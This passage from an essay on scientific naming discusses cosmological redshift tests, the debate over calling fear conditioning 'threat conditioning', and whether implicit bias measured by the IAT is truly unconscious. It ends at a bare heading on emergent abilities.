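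Such a wide allowance makes this a weak measurement of the fourth power, but it is much stronger evidence against tired light. When Lubin and Sandage recalculated the galaxies' sizes for a static universe, the measured dimming was about 2.9, against a prediction of 1.9. Tired light would therefore require the galaxies to have been fainter when they were younger, but galaxies fade as their stars age.

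### Supernovae as clocks

Olin Wilson suggested another test in 1939. In an expanding universe, light from the end of an event has further to travel than light from its beginning, so the event appears to last longer by a factor of 1 + z. In a static universe with tired light, both take the same time to arrive, so the duration does not change. The test needs events whose actual duration is known, and Wilson proposed supernovae. Type Ia supernovae, exploding white dwarf stars, all brighten and fade in much the same way. If the universe is expanding, one that is bright for 70 days should appear bright for 140 days at z = 1.

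Astronomers first measured the effect in a single distant supernova in 1996. By 2001 a team had measured it in 35 supernovae and fitted the stretching as (1 + z)^b, where b = 1 means the full effect and b = 0 means none. They found b = 1.07 ± 0.06.

White, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program*, used 1,504 supernovae with redshifts up to about 1.2. They first found, without assuming time dilation, that the brightness curves lined up best when b was about 1. They then compared each supernova with a reference curve built from others and obtained b = 1.003 ± 0.005 (statistical) ± 0.010 (systematic). They treat the second result as a consistency check, because they had already divided the times in the reference curves by 1 + z. When they skipped that division, the data still ruled out b = 0.

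Supernovae fade more slowly in red light than in blue, so White and colleagues had to compare light that had left the supernovae at similar wavelengths, and they used z to find it. In a note on language, they explain that using z does not assume the answer, since nobody disputes the shifts, only whether recession causes them.

Neither test distinguishes expanding space from Milne's model, in which galaxies move through existing space. As Hubble and Tolman noted, Milne's theory predicts nearly the same observations as one of the expanding models. The tests do rule out the static universe with tired light that Hubble had found plausible.

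### What the wording accounts for

Zwicky proposed the main alternative in response to a paper that used the word "velocity" almost throughout, and Tolman had the formula for the first test by 1930. Both came before Hubble and Humason explained what they meant by "apparent", so the loaded word did not stop either man. The long delays came afterwards, between 1930 and the 1990s for surface brightness and between 1939 and 1996 for supernovae. The instruments explain these delays well enough, since nobody could measure the faint images or follow enough distant supernovae with the telescopes of the 1930s.

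The theory that survived did not come from cautious naming either. Physics Today's *historical notes on the expanding universe* emphasize that Lemaître derived the relation in 1927 from an explicitly expanding universe. He read the shifts as effects of expansion two years before Hubble's paper and without Hubble's reserve. Few theorists knew of expanding models then, and in 1930 Lemaître had to remind Arthur Eddington of his paper, after Eddington and de Sitter had publicly puzzled over the problem Lemaître had already solved.

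The wording may have helped more modestly, by making it easier to keep both hypotheses in the same calculation. Hubble and Humason could publish the correction that held under either hypothesis and leave the disputed one for a later test. But Hubble also had other reasons for doubt, including the enormous speeds and the short age they implied for the universe, and he would probably have looked for tests whatever he called the shifts. His careful language and his doubts appeared together, as they did in Cavendish's work on latent heat.

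Astronomers now usually report the redshift z itself for distant galaxies. Multiplying z by c approximates velocity only when z is small. At z = 1.2 it gives 360,000 km/s, which is faster than light. To get a recession velocity from a large redshift, astronomers first have to choose a model of how the universe has expanded.

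## Fear conditioning: naming a defensive response after a feeling

Fear conditioning is a laboratory procedure in which an animal or a person learns to expect something unpleasant after a harmless signal. In the standard version, a rat hears a tone and then gets a mild electric shock. After a few pairings, it freezes when it hears the tone alone. The name suggests that the rat freezes because it feels afraid, but the experimenter has recorded only the freezing. Hubble marked a similar gap between name and measurement by writing "apparent" before "velocity". Psychologists who studied conditioning usually kept the plain word "fear" and gave it a technical definition. LeDoux, a neuroscientist who had long studied the brain circuits involved, proposed the name "threat conditioning" instead in *Coming to terms with fear* (2014).

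### What the experimenter records

Researchers measure how long a rat freezes, as well as its heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and stress hormones. If they then play the tone many times without a shock, the responses fade, which psychologists call extinction. The responses often return later.

Experiments on people are also called fear conditioning, but *Don't fear 'fear conditioning'* (Lonsdorf, Menz and colleagues, 2017) shows that they differ from animal experiments in many ways. Human studies mostly use pictures or shapes as signals. Researchers record sweating, the strength of a startled eye-blink, or brain activity, and also ask people what they felt. Volunteers have usually helped to set the strength of the shock and can stop the experiment at any time, whereas a rat usually cannot escape the shock and has never felt it before, so the experiment is probably much less frightening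 for people.

"Fear conditioning" can also mean either the procedure or the learning it produces. Michael Fanselow, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, warns against confusing the two in Scientific American's *On the Nature of Fear*, a discussion among six researchers. A weak shock may annoy a rat without frightening it. If a toxin follows a new flavour, the animal comes to dislike the taste but does not defend itself as it would against a predator. An experimenter can therefore carry out the procedure correctly without producing fear, even in Fanselow's sense, which does not depend on feelings.

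### From Watson's reflex to Bolles's fear system

John Watson, the founder of behaviourism, and Rosalie Rayner published the first human fear-conditioning experiment in 1920. They made a small boy, "Little Albert", afraid of a rat by pairing it with a loud noise. Watson had rejected consciousness as a subject for psychology but kept the word "fear", using it for a reflex that training could attach to a new stimulus. According to LeDoux, B. F. Skinner then treated fear as a disposition to behave in certain ways after unpleasant experiences. Edward Tolman treated it as an intervening variable linking a threat to the animal's defensive behaviour.

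O. Hobart Mowrer and Neal Miller, who had worked with Clark Hull, gave fear a larger role. They studied rats that could avoid a shock by performing some action after a warning signal. On their account, the signal sets off a learned drive, fear, and the action removes the signal. The resulting drop in fear rewards the action, so the rat repeats it. Robert Bolles argued instead that the signal activates a fear system that limits the animal to the defences typical of its species. This would explain why rats, which readily learn to press a lever for food, find it nearly impossible to learn this when they are frightened.

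Mowrer explicitly used "fear" to mean a conscious feeling, which he wrote must always be present as "the cause of the observed behavior". Most others were less clear about what they meant. Bolles wrote of the "frightened rat", and some papers put "fear" in quotation marks in one place but not in another, without explaining the difference.

LeDoux e-mailed several of the researchers to ask what they had meant by "fear". The four who replied, Robert Rescorla, Bruce Overmier, Donald Levis and Fanselow, all said that they had used it as a term defined by observable events. Rescorla did not find references to subjective experience "especially useful", and Fanselow thought that scientific definitions should replace the layman's view. If these recollections from a few people are accurate, specialists used the word for decades without taking it to mean that rats have feelings. Readers who did not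 know the technical definition were more likely to misread it. LeDoux admits that he too had said "we used freezing as a measure of fear", although he knew the definition.

### LeDoux's case for a new name

By the 2010s neuroscientists could describe much of the process without mentioning fear. Signals from the tone and the shock meet in the lateral amygdala, part of a small structure deep in the brain. At first the tone activates the cells there only weakly. When the shock strongly activates them at the same time, the connections that carry the tone's signal become stronger. Later the tone alone sets off activity that reaches the central amygdala, which triggers freezing and the changes in heart rate and hormones.

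LeDoux had called this circuit the "fear system", though he had long argued that it was distinct from whatever produces conscious fear. He now calls the name a mistake. He argues that the circuit explains the animal's behaviour without an intervening feeling, and that in people, who can report their feelings, the same responses occur without conscious fear. Researchers therefore have no good reason to treat a feeling as the cause of freezing in rats. LeDoux accepts that rats may feel afraid, but doubts that science can settle whether they do. In his view, people feel fear when they become aware that they are in danger. The amygdala contributes to this awareness indirectly, for example by raising arousal.

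Some of his evidence comes from people with brain damage. People with damage to the hippocampus, which is necessary for conscious memory of events, cannot remember the conditioning, but their bodies still respond to the signal. People with amygdala damage remember it but do not show the conditioned response. These cases clearly separate the response from conscious memory, but they are weaker evidence about feelings, since a person can remember that a tone came before a shock without being afraid of the tone.

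Researchers have studied feelings more directly by showing people threatening images subliminally. The images still activated the amygdala and caused bodily responses, but people reported no particular feeling, even when the experimenters told them to look for one. Patients with "blindsight", who have damage to the visual cortex and respond to things they do not consciously see, showed the same pattern. Bodily responses to a threat can evidently occur without reported fear. But these stimuli are weak or degraded, so a stronger signal through the same circuit might have produced a feeling.

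LeDoux's last case is a woman with damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain who could still feel fear. The finding surprised the researchers who reported it, and leading journals ran dramatic headlines. LeDoux points out that it is surprising only to someone who thinks the amygdala produces fearful feelings. He blames the ambiguous use of "fear" for that belief, and given the headlines, he may be right about journalists. But some scientists held it as an explicit theory. Jaak Panksepp, for example, argued that a single system below the cortex produces both the feeling and the behaviour.

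LeDoux considered Pavlov's term "defense conditioning" as a new name. Pavlov thought the signal comes to trigger the same reflex as the shock, but a shock makes a rat jump and run, whereas the tone makes it freeze. LeDoux thinks it is more accurate to say that the tone has become a threat, which he defines as a stimulus that elicits defensive responses. He would keep "fear" for the feeling and call the circuit a "defensive survival circuit".

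"Threat" and "defence" are also interpretations, though more modest ones. They imply that the tone signals danger to the animal and that freezing helps protect it. A fully neutral description would be "freezing after tone–shock pairings".

### Did the name misdirect drug research?

The most serious charge against the old vocabulary is that it hampered the search for treatments. LeDoux and Pine (2016), in *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety*, begin with how anxiety drugs are usually screened. Rats and mice avoid bright, open spaces, where predators could easily catch them. A new compound that makes them spend more time in the open becomes a candidate for treating anxious people. But patients seek help because of how they feel, and doctors judge a treatment largely by whether patients say they feel better. If feelings and defensive behaviour come from different circuits,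 a drug that makes rats bolder may not make people less anxious.

Their best example is a group of drugs that block receptors for corticotropin-releasing hormone (CRH), which is involved in the stress response. Over about 20 years, researchers repeatedly found that these drugs reduced defensive behaviour in rodents. The drugs also reached the intended receptors in people, but did little for patients. LeDoux and Pine consider this consistent with their theory, but say that nobody yet knows how much existing drugs act on feelings and how much on behaviour.

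The CRH result has other possible explanations. The hormone may matter less in human anxiety disorders than in a rat's response to an open space, even if one system produces both feelings and behaviour. A drug that made patients less avoidant and calmed their bodies but left their feelings unchanged would be stronger evidence for two systems. LeDoux and Pine also describe stalled progress across psychiatry and a drug industry that has cut its investment in psychiatric drugs. The word "fear" cannot explain the lack of progress on other disorders.

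It is harder still to show that researchers chose these tests because of the name rather than the theory or convenience. Rats cannot report how they feel, so a laboratory that screens drugs on them has to measure behaviour or physiology, whatever it calls the result. Anyone who agreed with Panksepp would also have expected the tests to work. The open-space test raises the same problem under the name "anxiety", but it is not fear conditioning. Some researchers tested drugs on conditioned fear itself, by measuring how much more strongly an animal startles when the signal is present. *Pharmacological modulation of conditioned fear in the fear-potentiated startle test* found 201 such experiments in 68 articles. The first appeared in 1965, and publications peaked between 2000 and 2010, so interest in the test was already falling when LeDoux proposed the new name.

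The old name did not prevent people from testing whether feelings and responses go together, either. LeDoux and Pine cite work from as early as 1968 for their claim that the two correlate poorly. So more than forty years before the proposal, psychologists had a reason to doubt that behaviour measures felt fear. The attempt to apply this to drug screening came late, and the name may have contributed to that delay by making bolder rats sound less anxious.

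### The case for one fear system

In *A return to the psychiatric dark ages with a two-system framework*, Fanselow and Pennington (2018) reject both the theory and the new terminology. They define fear as a coordinated reaction to danger, in which a central generator drives feelings, behaviour and bodily changes. The generator acts through separate pathways, so one effect can be lost while others remain. In animals, damage to the hypothalamus can disrupt changes in heart rate and blood pressure but leave freezing intact, while damage to the periaqueductal gray, a region of the midbrain, can do the opposite. On this view, fear responses that occur without the feeling do not prove that the feeling has a separate source.

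Fanselow and Pennington explain the subliminal experiments in the same way. A weak threat might activate the generator enough to change a person's heart rate but not enough to produce a feeling. If the two systems were independent, some people should also feel afraid without any bodily or behavioural response, and Fanselow and Pennington know of no such case. LeDoux maintains in Scientific American that fear can occur without some or all of the responses that the lower circuits trigger, because the brain can simulate what is missing. A clear case of fear without any of these responses would be strong evidence for his view.

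The effects of amygdala damage are hard for both theories to explain. Researchers exposed a patient known as S.M., who has no working amygdala, to live snakes and spiders, a haunted house and frightening films. She never reported more than minimal fear, either during these tests or over three months of daily life. This would be expected if the amygdala is part of a common generator. Yet she and others with similar damage panicked when they inhaled carbon dioxide. Fanselow argues that this is because panic is a response to the most immediate threats and depends more on the periaqueductal gray. He and Pennington add that the patients who kept their feelings also kept their bodily and behavioural responses, which the two-system theory does not predict.

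LeDoux and Pine can account for S.M.'s lack of fear by saying that she lost the amygdala's indirect contribution to feelings. This is plausible, but it makes their theory hard to test with such patients, because the theory is then compatible with feelings either surviving the damage or fading. Fanselow and Pennington's theory can similarly fit either result, since they think other regions can take over from a damaged amygdala. But they have animal evidence for this, because rats with amygdala damage can overcome the deficit with much more training.

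The two sides also disagree about how closely feelings and bodily responses go together. Fanselow and Pennington cite studies in which people's reported feelings, sweating and heart rate changed together during learning and extinction. In a discussion published in *The nature and neurobiology of fear and anxiety* (Grogans, Bliss-Moreau and colleagues, 2023), the psychologist Lee Anna Clark describes the correlations between feelings and bodily responses across people as low to moderate. She adds that nobody has systematically checked whether each person is consistent over time. Both sides could be partly right, because one person may sweat heavily at mild fear and another hardly at all, even if each sweats more when more afraid.

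Meijer, Carpino and colleagues (2026) tested the amygdala's role without relying on brain damage. In *The human amygdala in threat learning and extinction*, they aimed ultrasound at the amygdala in 25 healthy people who were learning which snake pictures came before a shock. The ultrasound slowed the learning, as measured by sweating, and the learned response later faded faster. Ultrasound aimed at the hippocampus in another 25 people had no such effect. Stimulating the amygdala did not change how unpleasant or arousing people said they found the pictures, which fits the two-system theory. But participants gave these ratings only after the task, so the study could have missed a brief difference in feeling early on. The ultrasound also led people to overestimate how often the threatening picture had come before a shock, so it did affect a conscious judgement.

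Fanselow and Pennington argue that the old approach has worked well for developing treatments. Animal tests correctly predicted that benzodiazepines would reduce anxiety, and Joseph Wolpe based the forerunner of modern exposure therapy on experiments with dogs and rats. LeDoux and Pine discuss D-cycloserine as a disappointment. Researchers hoped the drug would improve exposure therapy by speeding up extinction, but after promising early trials, the first 21 studies together showed no overall benefit. Fanselow and Pennington reply that even this case supports the old approach, because experiments in rats had already given reason for doubt. The drug sped up extinction in rats, but the fear still came back, and several animal studies had mixed results. Researchers had chosen it because doctors already used it for other conditions, not because it was especially potent.

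I find this reply convincing for D-cycloserine. It explains the CRH drugs less well, which had consistent results in rodents but poor clinical results. The success of benzodiazepines is compatible with both theories, since these drugs can act on cortical and subcortical circuits.

Fanselow and Pennington worry that the two-system view would make animal research useless for studying fear and leave only self-reports, which a proud soldier or a patient who wants a prescription may distort. This overstates the proposal, because LeDoux and Pine want to keep animal research for symptoms such as excessive avoidance and bodily arousal, and they say that the two systems interact. Fanselow and Pennington's stronger objection concerns this interaction. They argue that input from the defensive circuits is what distinguishes fear from other conscious states in LeDoux's own diagrams, which brings the theory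 close to a single generator. LeDoux can answer that some fears, such as the fear of failure or of a meaningless life, need no defensive circuit.

The dispute about words depends on this dispute about the brain. LeDoux and Pine want to restrict "fear" to feelings because, in their view, using it for behaviour as well implies that one circuit produces both. Fanselow uses "fear" for the whole coordinated reaction, most of which the restriction would exclude by definition. A researcher who adopts the full new vocabulary accepts a good part of the two-system theory. One who adopts only "threat conditioning" accepts much less, because that term describes the signal and is compatible with either theory. Researchers can also draw LeDoux's distinction without the new words. Ralph Adolphs, another participant in the Scientific American discussion, uses "fear" for the state that explains defensive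 behaviour, separates it from the feeling, and takes no position on how the two are related.

### Two names in use

Three years after the proposal, representatives of fourteen European laboratories published guidelines for human experiments that kept the old name, under the title *Don't fear 'fear conditioning'*. Lonsdorf and colleagues found the field's terminology ambiguous, but they mostly tried to distinguish the procedure, which they call "fear acquisition training", from the process it is meant to produce, which they call "fear learning". They also note that researchers may describe the same test as "immediate extinction" or "immediate fear recall", depending on what they want to study. They refer readers to LeDoux on the question of fear versus threat.

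Beckers, Hermans and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding clinical fear and anxiety through the lens of human fear conditioning*, mention LeDoux's distinction but decline to adopt it. They use "fear" as shorthand for feelings, bodily changes and behaviour together. That year *The Basolateral Amygdala*, a review of animal and human work, used "threat conditioning" in its title. In 2024 *Dimensionality and optimal combination of autonomic fear-conditioning measures in humans* opened with "Fear conditioning, also termed threat conditioning", treating the terms as interchangeable.

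Recent papers often mix the terms "threat" and "fear". *Model-Free and Model-Based Learning in Human Fear Conditioning* describes how researchers study "threat learning" with "fear-conditioning paradigms". *Unconditional stimulus deflation is stimulus specific*, a rodent study, switches between "freezing" and "fear" in the way LeDoux objected to. Meijer and colleagues, however, write "threat conditioning" throughout. The US National Institute of Mental Health's research framework includes the category "acute threat", but according to *Dependence of psychopharmacological drug effects on early social stress experience*, scientists still study it mostly with tests related to fear conditioning.

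Published counts are a better guide to the size of the field than to how the names compare. *Sound check, stage design and screen plot* reported in 2018 that a search for "fear conditioning" in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, found more than 7,000 publications since 2000, with numbers still rising. *Navigating the garden of forking paths for data exclusions* found 854 records from the six months up to March 2019, but it combined the results for both names. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* also had to search for both, since either name alone could have missed experiments that used the same procedure.

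## Implicit bias: naming a reaction-time score after an unconscious attitude

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures how much faster a person sorts words and pictures under one rule than under another. Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced it in 1998. Anyone can take it on the Project Implicit website, which might tell a visitor that they have a moderate automatic preference for White people over Black people. Psychologists commonly call the result a measure of implicit bias, and many have taken "implicit" to mean that people don't know they have the bias. LeDoux and Fanselow disagreed about how a rat's freezing relates to fear, but both knew that people can report fear. An unconscious attitude is supposed to be one that people can't report, so those who use "implicit" in this sense are making a claim about self-knowledge that a sorting time cannot establish.

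### From sorting times to a score

A race IAT has five basic steps:

1. Press the left key for Black faces and the right key for White faces.
2. Press left for unpleasant words and right for pleasant words.
3. Sort faces and words together, with Black faces and unpleasant words on the left and White faces and pleasant words on the right.
4. Sort only the faces again, with the sides swapped.
5. Sort both together again, now with White faces and unpleasant words on the left and Black faces and pleasant words on the right.

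Some participants get the two pairings in the opposite order, because practice at one makes the other harder. Someone who finds it easier to put White faces with pleasant words will be faster in step 3 than in step 5. Since 2003, researchers have usually expressed the difference as a D score:

D = (average time in step 5 − average time in step 3) / standard deviation of the times in both steps

Suppose a person takes 600, 700, 800 and 900 milliseconds on four items in step 3, and 650, 750, 900 and 1,000 on four in step 5. The averages are 750 and 825, so the difference is 75. The standard deviation of all eight times, a measure of their spread, is about 138, so D = 75 / 138 ≈ 0.54. A person who took twice as long on every item would have a difference of 150 but the same D, so people don't get high scores just for being slow. Real tests use many more items and have rules for errors. By a common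 convention, scores between 0.35 and 0.65 count as "moderate".

The procedure shows only that this person found one pairing easier on this occasion. Saying that the person associates White with pleasant is one inference beyond that, calling the association an attitude is a second, and calling the attitude unconscious is a third.

### A name older than the test

Greenwald and Banaji (1995) applied the word "implicit" to attitudes before the reaction-time score existed. In *Implicit Social Cognition*, they took the word from research on memory. People who have glanced at a list of words tend to use those words later to complete word fragments, even when they can't remember the list. By analogy, they defined implicit attitudes as "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified) traces of past experience" that affect how people feel, think or act towards something.

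In their examples, people don't notice how an attitude affects their judgment. In one experiment, male students gave an essay a higher mark when a photograph showed that its female author was attractive. Such a student may know that he finds her attractive, but he doesn't notice that this raised the mark. Goedderz (2023) argues that later researchers often misread the definition as saying that people cannot know the attitude itself.

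Greenwald and Banaji made the misreading easy. In their abstract they described behaviour operating "in an implicit or unconscious fashion", and in a footnote they said that "implicit" and "explicit" cover several overlapping distinctions, including unconscious and conscious, automatic and controlled, and indirect and direct. They acknowledged that their strategy of looking for parallels with memory research gave little opportunity to falsify the general thesis, since a researcher could blame a result that didn't fit on a badly chosen measure. They also said that many implications were untestable because nobody could yet measure how individuals differ in these effects. The IAT offered such a measure three years later.

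Russell Fazio led a separate line of research, which started from the idea that seeing something automatically activates a person's evaluation of it. In Fazio's priming task, a face appears just before a word, and the researcher measures whether the face speeds up or slows down the person's judgement of the word as good or bad. Fazio assumed that people's questionnaire answers differ from these results when they have the time and motive to control what they say. On his account they are unwilling to report the evaluation, whereas on the popular reading of Greenwald and Banaji they are unable to. Psychologists came to describe both kinds of task as implicit measures of what people are "unwilling or unable" to report, a phrase that leaves open the question they disagreed about.

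### Weak correlations as a success

For years, the main evidence that IAT scores reflect unconscious attitudes was that they differed from what people said about themselves. A 2005 meta-analysis of 126 studies found an average correlation of only 0.24 between the IAT and self-reports. For most new tests, this would be a warning sign that one of the two measures attitudes badly. Cronbach and Meehl's imaginary anxiety test, for example, gained credibility by agreeing with an existing scale. But researchers who assumed that the IAT measures unconscious attitudes took the low correlation as evidence that those attitudes differ from the ones people report.

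The inference is also invalid, because the correlations could be low for reasons other than people not knowing their attitudes. Hall and Payne (2010), in *Unconscious influences of attitudes and challenges to self-control*, found the unconscious interpretation so widespread that researchers rarely justified or tested it. They discussed several alternatives, including the possibility that people notice an uneasy gut reaction but don't regard it as their real attitude.

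Measurement error is another reason IAT scores may correlate weakly with questionnaire scores. Schimmack's *defund implicit bias research* (Replication Index, 2020) reports low retest correlations for the IAT. When people repeated the test within a few hours, their two scores correlated at about 0.4, and a larger study with a gap of days found 0.22 to 0.30. The highest correlation that two imperfect tests can show is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With 0.4 for the IAT and, say, 0.8 for a questionnaire, the maximum is √0.32, or about 0.57. A true correlation of 0.42 would then appear as 0.24.

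Psychologists tested early on whether indirect measures and self-reports disagree because people are unwilling to report their attitudes. In 1995, before the IAT existed, Fazio and his colleagues found that priming scores and questionnaires agreed better among people who cared little about controlling prejudice. Payne found the same pattern in 2001 with a task in which people who have just seen a Black face more often mistake a tool for a gun. In 2005 Jason Nier led half his participants to believe that the experimenter would detect any false answers. Their self-reports correlated with the indirect measure, while those of the other participants did not.

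These results are hard to explain if people have no access to their attitudes. But the correlations are only indirect evidence of awareness because, as Goedderz points out, they depend on many other things too. A direct test has to ask people what they think the measure will show.

### Asking people to predict their scores

In 2014, Hahn, Judd, Hirsh and Blair asked participants to predict their results on five Implicit Association Tests, which compared Black, Asian and Latino people with White people, celebrities with ordinary people, and children with adults. Participants also rated their feelings about each group, and then took the tests. For each person, the researchers correlated the five predictions with the five scores. The median correlation was 0.65.

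Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick (2022), in *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures*, report that participants predicted their IAT scores accurately whether or not they had taken an IAT before, and whether the researchers described it as a test of true beliefs or of cultural associations. Participants also predicted their own scores better than they predicted those of people in general. Yet their ordinary self-reports correlated with their IAT scores as weakly as in earlier studies. The old argument would conclude from this weak correlation that the participants were unaware of their attitudes, even though they could predict their scores.

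The figure of 0.65 measures how well each person predicted the pattern of their own scores. Someone who predicts preferences of 1, 2 and 3 points and then gets D scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 has predicted the pattern perfectly, even if they would call the last preference "slight" and the website would call it "strong". Such mismatches may be why so many visitors are surprised by their results. Gawronski and colleagues argue that this surprise isn't evidence of unawareness, because the cut-offs between labels are arbitrary. That is fair, but Hahn's participants also thought they were less biased than other people, which must have been a real mistake for many of them.

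Participants might also have predicted their scores from common knowledge about which groups people tend to prefer. Goedderz and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness and Calibration*, therefore asked 105 people in Cologne to predict their scores on IATs comparing bread with croissants, cake, crispbread and other baked goods, because tastes in these vary more than preferences for social groups. They predicted the pattern of their own scores about as well as participants in earlier studies had for social groups. Their predictions reflected differences between people more accurately than in those studies, partly because they were more willing to call a preference for cake strong than a racial preference. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, found that people could also predict their scores on tests of gender stereotypes, and that their predictions were more accurate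 than shared knowledge alone would allow.

*Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 exact replications of the 2014 study and found an average correlation of 0.56 after correction. The correlation was 0.61 in laboratories but 0.37 online, and 0.60 among students but 0.36 among the general public. Hahn ran or closely supervised all 17 replications, so replications by independent groups would be stronger evidence.

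The most serious challenge comes from *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined*, which reports eight experiments with 6,794 participants. Participants learned new attitudes in the laboratory that moved their implicit scores and self-reports in opposite directions. If people can feel what an implicit measure picks up, their predictions of their implicit scores should have followed it, but on average they followed the self-reports. Among participants whose two evaluations pointed in opposite directions, the predictions had almost no relation to the implicit scores (a standardized coefficient of 0.06, against 0.35 for the rest).

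This is good evidence that people often work out their scores from other things they know. But such inference doesn't fully explain Hahn's results, since his participants' predictions were much more accurate than their self-reports. An attitude learned minutes ago may also produce a fainter gut reaction than one built up over years. And a person who correctly infers a bias still knows about it, though perhaps only as they might know about someone else's.

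"Unconscious" can also describe an attitude that people are not thinking about at the time but could report if they paid attention to it. In *Trait-unconsciousness, State-unconsciousness, Preconsciousness, and Social Miscalibration in the Context of Implicit Evaluations*, Hahn and Goedderz think their data may support this weaker claim, but they reject the idea that the attitudes are always inaccessible.

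The 2014 test came 16 years after the IAT and 19 years after the definition. It required a rating scale and a few IATs, so a lack of tools can't explain the delay. The theory can explain much of it, because a researcher who believes people cannot know their attitudes has little reason to ask them. Fazio's followers, who used similar measures but a different theory, tested unwillingness early. But the 1995 theory, read carefully, did not say that people are unaware of the attitudes themselves. Researchers added that claim later, and the everyday association of "implicit" with "unconscious" probably helped.

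### Does the bias change behaviour?

Calling the score a bias also implies that it is related to how people treat others. Karpinski and Hilton (2001) tested this in *Attitudes and the Implicit Association Test* and found that self-reported attitudes predicted behaviour in their study but the IAT did not. Several later meta-analyses found a small positive relation between IAT scores and behaviour on average, though they disagreed about its size.

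A correlation doesn't show whether the attitude causes the behaviour. If it does, changing the attitude should change what people do. Patrick Forscher, Calvin Lai and colleagues tested this in a 2019 meta-analysis of 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The studies had tried many methods of changing scores on implicit measures, such as showing videos of Black people who contradict stereotypes. Forscher's team used network meta-analysis, which can estimate how two methods compare even if no study has tested them side by side, as long as separate studies have compared each with a similar control group.

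Many of the methods changed the scores, but usually by less than 0.3 standard deviations. Behaviour hardly changed, and the changes in scores did not explain the changes in behaviour. Lai (2018) presented the findings in a talk titled *Experimentally Induced Changes in Implicit Measures Do Not Influence Behavior. Why?* Most studies used brief interventions on university students. Neuroscience News' *Change the bias, change the behavior?* quotes Lai as saying that the team could not yet distinguish between the possible explanations.

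The meta-analysis is hard to interpret because a real causal effect could be too small to detect easily. Suppose that scores correlate at 0.2 with some behaviour, entirely because the attitude influences the behaviour. Shifting scores by 0.3 standard deviations should then shift behaviour by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations. If the test has a reliability of only 0.4, the expected shift rises to 0.06 / 0.4 = 0.15 standard deviations, assuming the method changes the underlying attitude and not just performance on the test. Even then, an experiment would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift. The meta-analysis is therefore strong evidence against the hope that a short exercise will change scores and thereby behaviour, but weaker evidence against any causal effect.

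In *The IAT Is Dead, Long Live the IAT*, Jost (2019) defends the research and regards many of the objections as old and partly ideological. Brownstein, Madva and Gawronski, in *Understanding Implicit Bias*, acknowledge significant problems but argue that the research still helps explain discrimination. Responses within a single IAT are more consistent than scores from repeated tests, with internal consistency mostly around 0.7 in the Cologne studies. A score can therefore measure something real on one day without measuring a fixed trait. Averaging over many people also removes much of the error. Payne and two colleagues argued in 2017 that implicit bias is better understood as a property of places and situations than of individuals.

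A small effect can also matter when it recurs. If bias lowers an applicant's chance of passing each of five selection stages from 50 to 48 per cent, the chance of passing all five falls from 3.1 to 2.5 per cent, a drop of nearly a fifth.

These are reasonable defences of the score as a rough indicator of bias, especially in groups, but they don't justify the word "unconscious". A county's average score cannot show whether its residents know their own attitudes, and harm can add up just as easily from biases that people know about. A 2019 meta-analysis by Benedek Kurdi and colleagues tested whether implicit measures predict behaviour better when people are unaware that it is biased. According to Gawronski and colleagues, it found no systematic difference. They add that studies seldom check awareness. In experiments on how far from a Black person someone chooses to sit, for example, researchers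 rarely asked participants whether they thought race had affected their choice.

### Separating the bias from the score

By 2020 "implicit" had many meanings. In their long review *Implicit?*, Corneille and Hütter (2020) identified three main ones: indirectly measured, automatic, and based on mental associations. They also found two hybrids, one combining the first two meanings and the other referring to gut reactions. In the review's subtitle, they describe implicitness as a "delusive" construct.

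None of the main meanings of "implicit" fits the tests well. By 2017, Greenwald and Banaji had moved to defining it as "indirectly measured". This definition is modest and correct for the IAT, but Gawronski and colleagues object that it also covers many measures that nobody calls implicit. The associative meaning depends on a disputed theory, since implicit measures also respond to how things are related. For example, scores can reflect whether something starts or stops an unpleasant event, not just that the two occurred together.

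Jan De Houwer proposed in 2019 to define implicit bias as a kind of behaviour. A person shows it when someone's race, gender or other social category affects their response automatically, which means in at least one of four ways: unconsciously, unintentionally, with little mental effort or in a way that is hard to control. The definition avoids a circular explanation in which people act in biased ways because they have implicit bias, and psychologists know they have it because of how they act. It also lets IAT effects count as implicit bias, because people find them hard to control. Gawronski and colleagues think this hides the problem. Most people notice during an IAT that one pairing is harder, so the effect can be hard to control and still fully conscious. De Houwer wants researchers to state which kind of automaticity they mean, but that would bring back the distinction between unintended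 and unconscious bias in different words.

Gawronski and colleagues reserve "implicit bias" for cases in which a social category affects people's behaviour without their being aware of it, and call the test result "bias on implicit measures". The proposal resembles the distinction some machine-learning researchers draw between a latent and the feature it is supposed to represent. Under this definition, an IAT alone cannot establish implicit bias. A researcher first has to show, for instance, that people judge the same application differently under a different name, and then that they don't realize it. Denials are not enough, because people may be hiding what they know. Gawronski and colleagues suggest studying people who are strongly motivated to avoid bias and able to correct for it. If the effect persists in this group, unawareness becomes a plausible explanation.

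In Replication Index's *Implicit Bias ≠ Unconscious Bias* (2022), Schimmack objected that this attaches a famous name to something nobody has shown to exist. He argued that "implicit bias" should mean the effects of automatic associations, which psychologists had studied for 30 years. He has a point, since Gawronski and Corneille (2024) concluded in *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects* that strong evidence of unawareness was "surprisingly scarce" for all three subjects in the title, including the behavioral effects that Gawronski had chosen to call implicit bias. But a name for an unproven phenomenon does little harm if its definition specifies what evidence would prove it. The proposal's larger weakness is that it keeps "implicit" in both names, where the word has a clear meaning in only one. Some critics would drop the word and speak of an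 "unconscious social categorization effect".

The older usage, in which "implicit" means unconscious, persists. *Are questionable research practices considered a successful career strategy?* (2025), which applies the IAT to scientists' views of research misconduct, quotes the 1995 definition and describes implicit associations as mostly inaccessible to the person who has them. *Further Evidence for Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2025), which extends the prediction studies to other implicit measures, still calls unawareness a "pervasive assumption". Schimmack's *Willful Incompetence* (Replication Index, December 2025) still argues that anyone who presents the IAT as a "window into the unconscious" has to show that it measures something people cannot report.

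## Emergent abilities: naming a jump in benchmark scores

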